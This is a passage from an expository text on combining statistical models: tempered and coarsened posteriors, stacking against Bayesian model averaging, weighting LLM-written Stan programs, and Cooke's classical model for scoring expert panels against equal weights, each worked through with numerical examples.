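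The third step averages the models' own losses, whereas ordinary Bayesian practice would score the combined forecast. Suppose two equally weighted models gave the outcome that occurred probabilities of 10% and 90%. The combined forecast is 50%, with a loss of 0.69. The models' own losses are 2.30 and 0.11, which average 1.20. The difference of 0.51 is a penalty for disagreement and would be zero if both models had given the same probability. Hypercompression depends on disagreement between models, so it does not improve a rate's SafeBayes score. When Grünwald and van Ommen instead chose the rate by the score of the combined forecast, they got a rate near one and no improvement.

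The total loss over the whole record can reveal a problem that the latest weights don't show. When two forecasters of a fair coin are equally wrong in opposite directions, one of them usually has nearly all the weight. But each time the lead passes from one to the other, the weights are nearly equal and the penalty is large.

In the regression with uneven noise, SafeBayes usually chose a rate near 0.4. It quickly found the four-input model, and raising the limit to 100 inputs hardly affected it. It needed about twice as many observations as it did with constant noise, as expected when half of them carry little information. When the models were correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than the standard posterior in this experiment.

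A 2012 theorem by Grünwald supports the method, but it requires a limit on how much the models' probabilities for the same outcome can differ. Models with normal noise violate this condition. The method is also slow. With 25 candidate rates and 100 observations, it computes 2,500 posteriors.

### Four ways to choose the rate

Pei-Shien Wu and Ryan Martin tested SafeBayes against three other ways to set the learning rate in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*. Holmes and Walker choose the rate at which the expected information gain from an update equals what it would be if the model were right. Lyddon and colleagues match the spread of the posterior to the spread of estimates from randomly reweighted data. Syring and Martin resample the data many times and adjust the rate until the 95% credible regions contain the original estimate in 95% of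 the resampled datasets.

In one test, the noise in a regression with four coefficients depended strongly on one of the inputs. Another test used a logistic regression with the wrong shape to estimate how much a medical measurement must improve before patients tend to say that a treatment worked. The table gives the results for the most severe version of each problem, with 400 observations. Coverage is the share of simulated datasets in which the nominal 95% region contained the true value.

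| Method | Uneven noise: average rate | Uneven noise: coverage | Wrong shape: average rate | Wrong shape: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.53 | 95% | 0.82 | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 0.78 | 84% | 0.89 | 29% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.89 | 81% | 1.00 | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 1.25 | 69% | 0.95 | 24% |

Syring and Martin's method did best when the noise was uneven. Wu and Martin say this is unsurprising, since Syring and Martin designed the method to get coverage right. (Martin is an author of both papers.) The estimated coefficients were about equally accurate under all four methods, so the choice of rate mainly affected the width of the regions.

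In the medical problem, every method failed, and more data made the results worse because the estimates approach a wrong value and the intervals narrow around it. With 100 observations, coverage was still between 73% and 75%. Wu and Martin then dropped the logistic model and scored each possible threshold by how many patients it misclassified. With this score, Syring and Martin's method covered the true threshold 96% of the time. SafeBayes covered it only 62% of the time because it chose a rate close to one.

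One recent proposal chooses the learning rate by checking whether data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that for a standard linear model with normal noise, this check cannot tell one rate from another at any sample size. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) proposes another method, and cites Wu and Martin's results as evidence that no single method reliably resolves severe misspecification.

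### A fixed rate and a shrinking rate

For the coin forecasters, who have no parameters to adjust, the learning rate multiplies the log odds that the data produce. A fixed rate of 0.1 reduces the average drift towards A from 0.027 per toss to 0.0027. The expected log odds then take about 1,700 tosses instead of 170 to give A 99% of the weight, but A still gets all the weight in the end.

The slower rate reduces false certainty. The chance that B holds over 99% of the weight peaks at about 9% under Bayes' rule. At a rate of 0.1 it stays below one in 100,000, because the drift has more time to overcome the noise before either forecaster builds such a lead. If the two start with equal weights, though, the rate doesn't affect which is ahead after any given toss.

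Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, proposed a rate that shrinks as data accumulate. They imagine that some ideal data follow the model exactly and that the observed data are a slightly distorted copy. The analyst therefore asks which models could have produced data close to the observations, instead of exactly those observations. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, and the allowed distance is uncertain, with an average of $1/\alpha$. The result, which Miller and Dunson call a coarsened posterior, is approximately a tempered posterior with the rate

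$$\eta_n=\frac{1}{1+n/\alpha}.$$

With few observations, the rate is close to one. With many, it falls in proportion to $1/n$, so the data never count for more than $\alpha$ observations in total. In the long run, the weight of model $k$ is proportional to

$$w_k\,e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_k)}.$$

For $\alpha=100$ and equal starting weights, the odds between the two coin forecasters settle at $e^{2.67}$, or about 14.5 to 1 in A's favour. The table shows A's weight when the log odds equal their expected value.

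| Tosses | Bayes' rule | Fixed rate of 0.1 | Coarsened, $\alpha=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99.5% | 63% | 86% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 93% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 93% |

The random variation in the log odds also shrinks toward zero under coarsening, so nearly every long run ends close to the same weights. For example, two equally wrong forecasters who say 40% and 60% each end up with about half the weight.

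Even though B keeps some weight, at odds of 14.5 to 1 the combined forecast is 41.6%, more than eight points below the true 50%. Setting $\alpha$ to about 15 would bring it to 50%, but only someone who already knew the coin was fair could work that out. The starting weights also affect the forecast forever. If A had started with 1% of the weight, it would end up with about 13%, and the forecast would settle near 62%. Too much tempering can also hurt the owners of a shared robot, as in the cake example, where it left both expecting less.

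Miller and Dunson suggest choosing $\alpha$ from the size of error the analyst will tolerate. If a coin's recorded frequency of heads may be off by about $\varepsilon$, they set $\alpha=1/(2\varepsilon^2)$, which is 1,250 for an error of two percentage points. Suppose an analyst gives equal starting weight to the coin being fair and to its having some unknown bias. If the records show 51% heads, the standard posterior eventually rejects fairness, even if the cause of the discrepancy is harmless. By Miller and Dunson's formula, the coarsened posterior probability that the coin is fair settles at about 96%. If the records show 56% heads, that probability falls to about 0.3%, so the method still detects errors well above the tolerance.

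Miller and Dunson also tried coarsening on a regression whose true curve was slightly bent, while the models assumed straight lines. With 10,000 observations, the standard 95% intervals for three of the six coefficients were far from the true values. All the coarsened intervals contained the true values, but one was much wider than it needed to be. Miller and Dunson used their knowledge of the true curve to choose $\alpha$, which an analyst with real data could not do.

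### When the rate hardly affects predictions

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) that, with enough data, the choice among fixed learning rates barely affects a model's predictions. Once the posterior has concentrated near the best-fitting parameter values, making it somewhat wider or narrower barely changes the average forecast. In their simulations, predictions were nearly the same across a wide range of rates even with moderate amounts of data. Searching for the rate that predicts best then gives unstable answers, because many rates predict about equally well.

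The proof requires the posterior to concentrate, so it does not contradict the regression experiment, where Bayes' rule went wrong before the posterior had concentrated. How much data is enough depends on the problem. After 200 tosses, the coin forecast is typically about 40% under Bayes' rule and 49% at a rate of 0.1, and the two agree only after a few thousand tosses. The theorem does not cover coarsened posteriors, because they never concentrate.

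*General Seemingly Unrelated Local Projections* (2024) tested tempering on a method that economists use to trace the effects of a shock over time. With 250 simulated observations, tempering generally improved coverage only slightly. When the data lacked the feature that made the model wrong, rates below 0.85 mostly made coverage worse.

### What tempering cannot do

A lower rate can widen a credible interval that is too narrow, but Jewson points out that a single rate cannot in general correct the intervals for all of a model's parameters at once. One interval may be too narrow while another is too wide. Some newer methods adjust the shape of the posterior for each parameter instead.

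Tempering also does not correct a model's assumption about how much outcomes vary. In the regression with uneven noise, even the best model in the set assumes a variance of 1/40 everywhere. Its 95% prediction intervals contain about 83% of the noisy observations and all of the noiseless ones. McLatchie and colleagues point out more generally that if the best model in a set is badly calibrated, a tempered posterior that concentrates on it will be too.

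A forecaster who gave zero probability to something that happened ends up with zero weight at any positive learning rate, because zero raised to a positive power is still zero.

Most importantly, tempering cannot add a missing model. As with the two advisers, no weights can produce a forecast outside the range of the forecasts supplied. The regression lacks a model that lets the noise vary with the inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that anyone who plotted their data would probably have chosen a better model, though they suspect that similar errors in real data are harder to spot. Jewson agrees that a better model would remove many of these problems, but warns that it may be harder to interpret and compute, and that even very complex models can be wrong.

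## Choosing weights by the performance of the combination: stacking against Bayesian averaging

Of the two coin forecasters, A says 40% and B says 65%. A weight of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B gives exactly the true 50%, but Bayes' rule eventually moves all the weight to A. Stacking finds the best weights by scoring the combined forecast instead of each forecaster separately.

David Wolpert introduced stacking in 1992. For a long time, people used it to combine point predictions, which are single best guesses of a number. Yao and colleagues extended it to forecasts that give a whole probability distribution.

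### How stacking finds the weights

Given $n$ observations, stacking uses the weights that maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y_i\mid y_{-i}),$$

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. Here $y_{-i}$ stands for all the observations except the $i$-th, and $p_k(y_i\mid y_{-i})$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to the $i$-th after learning from the others. The procedure has three steps:

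1. Leave out one observation, fit every model to the rest, and record the probability that each model gives to the missing one.
2. Do the same for every other observation. This produces a table with a row for each observation and a column for each model.
3. Search for the weights that give the combined forecast the best average log score over the rows.

Leaving observations out matters when models have adjustable parameters. A flexible model can fit the noise in the observations used to set its parameters, so scoring it on those same observations would give it weight for fitting noise.

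The coin forecasters never change their forecasts, so the first two steps only copy them down. If half the recorded tosses are heads, the average log score is −0.740 with all the weight on B, −0.714 with all of it on A, and −0.693 with 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B. Whenever the recorded frequency of heads is between 40% and 65%, stacking makes the combined forecast match it. If B said 42% instead of 65%, stacking would give B all the weight, because 42% is the closest a blend of the two forecasts could get to 50%.

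Fitting every model $n$ times can be slow, so Yao and colleagues fit each model once and then reweight the parameter values in its posterior to approximate leaving out each observation. Values that gave the left-out observation a low probability get more weight, as they would have if the model had been fitted without it. A smoothing step keeps a few extreme weights from dominating the result, and a diagnostic identifies observations that still require a refit.

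### One source for the whole record, or a blend for each toss

Bayesian averaging multiplies each forecaster's probabilities over the whole record and then averages the products. Stacking averages the forecasts for each toss and then multiplies the averages. Suppose the record is one head followed by one tail, and the weights are equal. A gives this sequence a probability of 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.240 and B gives it 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.228, so the Bayesian combination gives it 0.234. The stacked combination gives the head 0.525 and the tail 0.475, so it gives the sequence 0.525 × 0.475 = 0.249, which is higher than either forecaster's probability.

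Bayesian averaging assumes that one forecaster is the source of the entire record, and each forecaster's weight is the probability that it is that source. As tosses accumulate, one forecaster's weight shrinks toward zero. In stacking, the weights describe how to mix the forecasts on every toss. B's error keeps offsetting A's however long the record gets, so B keeps its weight.

A stacking weight is therefore neither the probability that a model is true nor a grade for its accuracy. Suppose a third forecaster, C, says 45% and is closer to the truth than A or B. Weights of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B give exactly 50%, and so do weights of 0.25 on B and 0.75 on C. These combinations score equally under stacking, so C, the best of the three forecasters, could get most of the weight or none. If a shared robot used such weights to decide how much each person's wishes count, B's wishes might get 40% of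 the weight because B's error happens to cancel A's.

In *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021) prove that if on nearly every occasion one model or another gives the outcome far more probability than all the rest do, each model's stacking weight is approximately the share of occasions on which it does best. In the coin example, A does better on every tail and B on every head, so this rule would give each a weight of one half. The approximation is inaccurate here because the two models' forecasts are too similar, but equal weights still have a log score only about 0.001 per toss lower than the best weights.

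### Noisy weights and changing coins

With little data, stacking weights are unreliable. After 20 tosses of the fair coin, stacking gives all the weight to A in 25% of runs and all of it to B in 13%. After 100 tosses, the stacked forecast still has a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Equal weights give 52.5%, which is off by only 2.5 points. Stacking does better on average only after about 400 tosses. This is one reason equal weights are often hard to beat in practice.

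The noise shrinks as data accumulate, and the weights settle near those of the best blend. After 2,000 tosses, A's stacking weight is typically between 0.55 and 0.65.

Stacking also relies on the future resembling the past. In the earlier example, someone replaces the fair coin after 2,000 tosses with one that lands heads 60% of the time. After 700 tosses of the new coin, about 52.6% of the whole record is heads, so the stacked forecast is 52.6%. Fitting the weights to only recent tosses makes them adapt faster but also makes them noisier. If stacking used only the last 200 tosses, the forecast would reach about 60% after 200 tosses of the new coin, but random variation would then move it by about 3.5 points.

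### Experiments with wrong models and with a right one

In their simplest experiment, Yao and colleagues drew data from a bell curve with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of one. The eight candidate models were bell curves of the same width, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Bayesian averaging eventually gives all the weight to the curve centred on 3, which has a KL divergence of 0.08. A blend with 60% on that curve and 40% on the one centred on 4 has the right mean, is slightly too wide, and has a KL divergence of about 0.01. In simulations with 3 to 200 observations, stacking had a better average log score than Bayesian averaging except in extremely small samples.

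The result depends on the score used to choose the weights. When Yao and colleagues chose weights that minimised the squared error of the combined mean, the mean was right but the forecast was broad and oddly shaped. Many blends have the same mean. For instance, putting about 66% of the weight on the curve centred on 1 and 34% on the one centred on 8 gives a mean of 3.4 but hardly any probability near 3.4.

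They also tested the effect of duplicate models by adding more and more copies of the curve centred on 4, with 15 observations. Each copy had its own starting weight, so Bayesian averaging moved towards 4 and predicted worse. The expected log odds between the curves centred on 3 and 4 are only 1.5 at this sample size, or about 4.5 to 1, so five copies can together get more weight than the better curve. Stacking's forecast stayed the same apart from small numerical fluctuations, because a copy makes no new blend possible. The copies share one weight, and the data do not determine how it is split between them. If ten people submitted the same model to a shared system, they would gain influence as a group under Bayesian averaging but not under stacking. An analyst can reduce the problem in Bayesian averaging by giving less starting weight to models with close neighbours, but must first identify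 those models.

The next experiment was a regression on 15 inputs, each of which affected the outcome a little. In one version, each of 15 models used a single input, so all were wrong. With 5 to 200 observations, stacking generally predicted best among seven methods. Bayesian averaging beat the methods that pick one model, but it lost this advantage with more data because it also ended up picking one model.

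In the other version, the first model used one input, the second used two, and so on, so the largest model was correct. With enough data, stacking gave that model all the weight, but so did most of the other methods, including picking the model with the best leave-one-out score. With very few observations, stacking was unstable. Yao and colleagues found their shortcut for the leave-one-out scores inaccurate when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter.

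Bayesian averaging did much worse than stacking in this version, even though one of the models was right. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the prior beliefs about the coefficients. Suppose the data put a coefficient between −1 and 1, and the analyst widens its prior from a standard deviation of 10 to 100. The fitted model predicts almost the same as before, but its posterior weight falls about tenfold, because the wider prior gives less probability to the values that fit well. A large model can lose weight this way for each of its many coefficients. Stacking avoids most of this penalty because it scores a model's predictions for each observation after fitting the model to the others.

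A zero weight is easy to misread. Yao and colleagues combined 48 regressions on 94 observations from US Senate elections, where two closely related variables were alternative explanations for the vote. For one of these variables, stacking gave almost no weight to any model that included it. Those models added nothing useful to the blend, but 94 observations are few for choosing among 48 models. In a study of 3,020 households in Bangladesh with contaminated wells, stacking gave most of the weight to a flexible model of who would switch to a safer well. It also gave 9% to a simple model, a special case of the flexible one, because the simple model damped a fluctuation that the flexible model produced at very short distances from a safe well.

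One can also estimate the models' weights and parameters together in one large mixture. With three simple regressions and 4 to 50 observations, this took about 30 times as long as stacking and predicted less well. Still, where practical, Yao and colleagues would rather build a larger model that includes the separate ones as special cases than combine finished models by any method.

### A Bayesian argument for stacking

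Stacking has a Bayesian interpretation, even though its weights are not beliefs about which model is true. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, treat choosing the weights as a decision. A Bayesian decision-maker picks the action with the smallest expected loss, and here the action is to use a particular combination of models. They proved that, under certain technical conditions, the average leave-one-out loss approaches the expected loss on the next observation as data accumulate, for squared error, absolute error and the log score. The stacking weights therefore approach the weights that a Bayesian decision-maker would choose.

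The proof requires independent outcomes and large samples. It applies to M-complete problems but not formally to M-open ones. Le and Clarke define M-open problems more strictly than most authors do, as those where nobody can conceive of a true process. Without a true process, it is unclear what the convergence would mean.

*Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* also points out that the convergence holds under the distribution the candidate models imply for the data, rather than the one the data come from. This is an awkward limitation when every candidate is wrong. The paper proves a result under the true distribution for stacking that combines the point predictions of certain Bayesian linear regressions. With enough data, the loss from the estimated weights gets arbitrarily close to the smallest loss any weights could achieve with the same models, so no single model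 on the list does better than the combination.

Le and Clarke also question the rule that weights must be positive and add up to one. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two unrelated effects, and each of two models predicts one of them. Each model should get a weight of one, but if the weights have to add up to one, each gets half, and the combined prediction is half the right size. Allowing negative weights would also let point forecasts of 40% and 42% heads combine to 50%, with weights of −4 and 5. But such weights are sensitive to small changes in the data, and one extra head in 100 tosses would change them to −4.5 and 5.5. Negative weights can also produce negative probabilities, so stacking of whole probability forecasts keeps the rule.

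### Weights that depend on the situation

Suppose Ana's sales model works better in ordinary weeks and Ben's works better in cold ones. A single pair of weights would be a compromise between the two kinds of week. Hierarchical stacking, proposed by Yao, Pirš and colleagues, lets the weights change with circumstances that the system can observe before forecasting.

They illustrate this with a number $x$ that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and an event that occurs with probability $x$. One model ignores $x$ and always predicts 50%, which is correct for someone who doesn't know $x$. The other predicts $\sqrt{x}$, which is wrong almost everywhere. The second model still has the better average log score, −0.58 against −0.69, because it uses $x$, but the first does better when $x$ is between about 0.25 and 0.67. A system that took this into account could rely on the first model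 in that range and on the second elsewhere.

The simplest way to learn such weights is to run stacking separately in each situation, but then rare situations have too few observations. With a continuous variable like temperature, there may be only one observation at each value. The best-scoring weights then just pick whichever model happened to do well on that observation. Hierarchical stacking avoids this by linking the situations. In situation $j$, the weight of model $k$ is

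$$w_{jk}=\frac{e^{\alpha_{jk}}}{\sum_l e^{\alpha_{jl}}},\qquad \alpha_{jk}\sim \text{normal}(\mu_k,\sigma_k),$$

where $\mu_k$ describes the model's typical standing and $\sigma_k$ describes how much that standing varies between situations. (One model serves as the reference, with its $\alpha$ fixed at zero.) If $\sigma_k$ is close to zero, every situation has the same weights, as in ordinary stacking. If it is very large, each situation gets weights from its own data alone. The method estimates $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ from all the data, so the weights in a rare situation stay near the common average unless its few observations strongly favour something else.

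Yao, Pirš and colleagues tested hierarchical stacking on the Bangladesh wells data with five models. They trained on 2,000 households, tested on the other 1,020, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. Hierarchical stacking had the best log score and the smallest gap between predicted and actual frequencies. This gap was largest when the weights were estimated independently for each situation, which made nearly all of them zero or one. Only 7% of respondents had a high school education or more, so chance largely determined the weights for that group.

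They also combined eight models to forecast polls one week ahead in the 2016 US presidential election, with weights that could differ by state. Because conditions kept changing, they used only the last four weeks of polls to estimate the weights. Hierarchical stacking predicted best overall. It did about as well as ordinary stacking in states with few polls and better in the others. Its lead was largest early in the year and shrank towards election day, as more polls made the models more alike.

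Weights that vary with the situation also help if the mix of situations changes. If next winter has more cold weeks, the weights for cold weeks still apply, whereas a single pair of weights would be tuned to the old mix. But they still apply only if the relation between weather and sales stays the same. If a competitor opens across the street, the weights for cold weeks may be out of date too.

A combination with a good average score can still predict poorly for a particular group. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan, 2024) suggests simulating data from the stacked forecast and comparing them with the real data group by group. The paper applies this check to inequalities in reading skill by gender and social background. A shared system could run the same check for each of its principals.

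### Candidate models written by a language model

A language model can now write many candidate models for the same problem, which makes the choice of weights more important. In *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025), a user describes a problem in ordinary words, lists the data and states what they want to predict. A language model then writes programs in Stan, a language for probability models. For most problems, it wrote 1,024. The system discards programs that don't run, fits the others and combines their predictions by Bayesian model averaging. A model's starting weight is in effect how often the language model writes it.

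In one example, the user supplies 22 days of rain records, with rain on 8 days, including the last three, and asks whether it will rain the next day. Many programs treat the days as independent and predict about a 36% chance of rain. Others let one day's weather affect the next and predict about 67%. A plain average of all the programs gives 57%. Bayesian averaging puts nearly all the weight on one program and gives 79%. The right answer isn't known, so the example cannot show which prediction is better.

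Domke found no obvious benefit from the weights in two larger tasks, about a politician's popularity and city temperatures. In the popularity task, one program again got essentially all the weight. The weights did help in a task about the density of gold along a rod. With 150 observations, only 71 of 16,384 programs ran, and one of them got almost all the weight, but its predictions were clearly better than those of the plain average. Concentrating the weight on a few programs can improve predictions when most of the candidates are poor.

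Near-copies also affected the results. In another example, a user has just received a coin from the US mint and gets 14 heads in 20 flips. The two highest-scoring programs received a weight of about 0.036 each. Several hundred near-identical programs received only about 0.0032 each, but their total weight was greater than that of the top two. How often the language model writes a particular model may indicate how plausible that model is, which would justify the extra weight, but it may also reflect coding habits rather than knowledge about coins.

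But the weights in this example look wrong. As printed, the two kinds of program give 14 heads in 20 flips almost the same probability, about 3.9% and 3.7%, so their weights should be nearly equal, yet they differ elevenfold. A likely cause is that Stan's usual notation omits constant factors from probability densities. This is harmless when fitting one model, but it distorts comparisons between models, and the omitted factors here differ tenfold. The winning program in the rain example has 21 noise terms, each with such a factor, so its large lead may have little to do with the rain.

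### Stacking the programs

Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, including Domke, replaced the Bayesian weights with stacking in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026). In three tasks based on US government data, the programs predicted a county's expected yearly losses from hurricanes, inland flooding or wildfire. For each task, a language model wrote 250 programs in NumPyro, another system for probability models. The researchers removed exact duplicates and programs that failed to run, trained the rest on 20 counties and tested the combinations on 10 others.

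The table shows the largest weights and the log scores on the test counties. The effective number of programs is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, so it equals one if a single program has all the weight and two if two programs share it equally.

| Task | Bayesian: top weight | Stacking: top weights | Stacking: effective number | Bayesian: score | Stacking: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
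| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | 1.6 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flooding | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | 1.9 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | 1.8 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Bayesian averaging put nearly all the weight on one program in every task. Stacking divided the weight among two or three, although the effective number of programs stayed below two. The two methods' test scores were almost the same. Stacking scored slightly worse for hurricanes, slightly better for wildfire and no differently for flooding.

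The stacking weights do not come from predictive performance alone. Bhide and colleagues subtract a penalty from the stacking score,

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(w^{\text{Bayes}}\,\|\,w),$$

which pulls the weights towards the Bayesian ones. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull, and they chose it by testing a few values on held-out data. When one program has nearly all the Bayesian weight, the penalty is roughly $-\lambda$ times the logarithm of the stacking weight on that program, so it becomes very large if stacking drops the program. The Bayesian favourite kept 59% of the weight for flooding and 33% for wildfire, and the penalty may be responsible for some of that. For hurricanes it kept almost nothing, so the leave-one-out scores must have outweighed the penalty. Those scores are themselves approximations that may understate some programs' performance more than others'.

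Bhide and colleagues conclude that spreading the weight did not make predictions worse. The results support this for these three tasks, but ten test counties are too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction. Equal scores also don't show that the weights express the right amount of uncertainty, as Bhide and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the result depends on how good and how varied the programs are.

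The programs may not have been very good. The losses are in millions of dollars, and a forecast that spread its probability evenly from zero to a trillion dollars would score about −138 in total on ten counties. Both methods scored well below that for flooding and wildfire, so the selected programs must have assigned almost no probability to the actual losses in at least some test counties. Because the log score has no lower limit, one or two such counties could make up most of the total and hide any difference between the methods on the others.

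The programs may not have been very varied either. For flooding, stacking moved 41% of the weight to a second program, yet the score did not change in the third decimal place. If the second program had given each test county 1% less probability than the first, the total would have dropped by about 0.04. Gains on some counties could have exactly cancelled losses on others, but more likely the two programs make nearly identical predictions. Bhide and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing the programs' code, so two programs that express the same model in different ways would both remain. Stacking can divide weight between such programs in any proportion without changing the forecast, and the division then looks like uncertainty between two models when there is only one.

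Comparing programs' outputs would catch more of these cases. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) treats programs from a language model as the same if they agree on all the inputs of interest, and adds up their weights. For probability models, the comparison would have to allow small differences between forecasts. Grouping the flood programs this way would show whether stacking had found a second useful model or only a copy of the first.

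## Expert panels and epidemic forecasts: performance weights against equal weights

For more than thirty years, analysts have weighted the members of expert panels by how well they answer test questions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a public forecasting project tried something similar with epidemic models. Records from both let us compare performance weights with the simplest alternative, equal weights.

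### How the classical model scores experts

Governments sometimes need a number that nobody can measure in time, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a method for combining experts' estimates of such numbers. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

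The experts also answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. One panel had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016 (the answer was 200).

The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth with probabilities $p=(0.05,\,0.45,\,0.45,\,0.05)$. Let $s_k$ be the share of $N$ seed questions whose true answer fell in the expert's interval $k$. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, defines the calibration score as

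$$C=\Pr\Bigl[\chi^2_3\;\ge\;2N\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k\log\frac{s_k}{p_k}\Bigr],$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large. The information score is the average over questions of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4}p_k\log\frac{p_k}{r_k},$$

where $r_k$ is the fraction of the question's range that interval $k$ covers. The range spans all the experts' values and the true answer, plus 10% at each end. Narrow intervals give a high information score whether or not they contain the truth. An expert's weight is proportional to $C$ times the information score, or zero if $C$ is below a cut-off.

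Suppose Carla and Dev sit on a panel that answers ten seed questions, each with a range of 0 to 100. Both always give 50 as their median, but Carla's 90% interval runs from 20 to 80 and Dev's from 40 to 60. Five true answers lie below 50 and five above. None is below 20 and one is above 80, so the shares of answers in Carla's four ranges are 0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The quantity on the right of the inequality is then 1.50, which a calibrated expert would reach 68% of the time. The table shows Dev's scores for two possible sets of true answers.

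| Expert | True answers outside the 90% interval | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1 of 10 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.155 |
| Dev | 4 of 10, evenly split | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.116 |
| Dev | 6 of 10, evenly split | 0.0018 | 1.15 | 0.002 |

Dev has three quarters of Carla's weight with four misses, but only 1/75 of it with six. Calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, while information scores seldom differ by more than a few times, so the weights depend mostly on calibration. Unlike the log score, the calibration score doesn't depend on how far a miss was from the truth.

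The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the highest product of calibration and information. The analyst could instead search directly for the weights that maximise this product, much as stacking does with the log score. Cooke rejects this because the resulting weights generally don't reflect how well each expert did. He thinks an expert's influence should not look haphazard, and that the scheme should discourage experts from biasing their answers to get a result they want.

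### Calibration is not predictive fit

A calibrated forecaster can predict worse than an uncalibrated one. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) imagines two people who each forecast rain on 1,000 days, giving each of the probabilities 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% on 100 days. For the first, it rains exactly as often as forecast. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. Cooke notes that the second forecaster gets the better quadratic score, 0.835 against 0.665, despite being very inaccurate statistically, and takes this as a reason not to weight experts by such scores.

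The log score also favours the second forecaster, who scores −0.31 per day against the first's −0.50. The second forecaster is more useful to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because their forecasts perfectly separate the rainy days from the dry ones. Bayes' rule and the classical model can therefore give most of the weight to different forecasters, even when both methods use the same record.

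Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the scheme encourages experts to report honestly on each question. By the formula above, it does not always. Suppose nine true answers have fallen inside an expert's 90% intervals, five below the median and four above. The expert happens to know the tenth answer. Responding honestly, with the truth inside the interval and above the median, gives a calibration score of 0.55. Deliberately setting the interval too low raises the score to 0.68, because a 90% interval should miss one time in ten. Cooke claims only that honesty maximises the expected score in the long run. In practice, an expert rarely knows where the other nine true answers fell.

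### The gain over equal weights

In an early comparison of 45 panels, the classical model scored higher than equal weights in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison measured success with the classical model's own formula, on the same seed questions used to set the weights.

To test the weights on questions that had not been used to set them, Clemen left out one seed question at a time, recomputed the weights and scored the combined forecast on the missing question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be luck. Cooke replied with 13 panels that had at least 16 seed questions each. He set the weights on one half of the questions, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 tests. If the tests were independent, chance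 alone would produce at least that many wins about 0.5% of the time. Cooke gives 0.12%, which is the figure for 21 wins. The two tests of each panel used the same experts, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 0.5% suggests.

Cooke also argued that leaving out one question at a time is unfair, because it raises the weight of experts who answered that question badly. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with two experts who give heads probabilities of 80% and 20%. After five heads and five tails, their Bayesian weights are equal and the combined forecast is 50%. Leaving out a tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, which raises the forecast of heads to 68%, and this forecast is then tested on the omitted tail. When each of the ten tosses is left out in turn, the combined forecasts give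 the full sequence about 1% of the probability it has under the 50% forecast.

But an exactly even record is the harshest case. When results are averaged over all possible records of a fair coin, leaving out one toss in ten gives the correct expected log score for weights learned from nine tosses. That score is 0.14 per toss worse than with equal weights, so the performance weights really do harm in this example. The calculation doesn't transfer directly to the classical model because that model's calibration score is not a sum over questions.

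Colson and Cooke then examined 33 panels from 2006 to 2015, on subjects from volcanoes to Asian carp in Lake Erie. Each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. They set the weights using 80% of the questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 panels. The ratio of the performance-weight score to the equal-weight score had a geometric mean of 1.44 and ranged from 0.44 to 7.5. When they used the same questions to set and test the weights, the average ratio was 3.36.

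*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 panels with 530 experts. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 42 panels, with an average score ratio of 1.63. The whole gain came from narrower forecasts. Average calibration was lower with performance weights, at 0.43 against 0.54, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.50. A user who mainly wants to avoid surprises might reasonably prefer the wider forecasts that equal weights produce.

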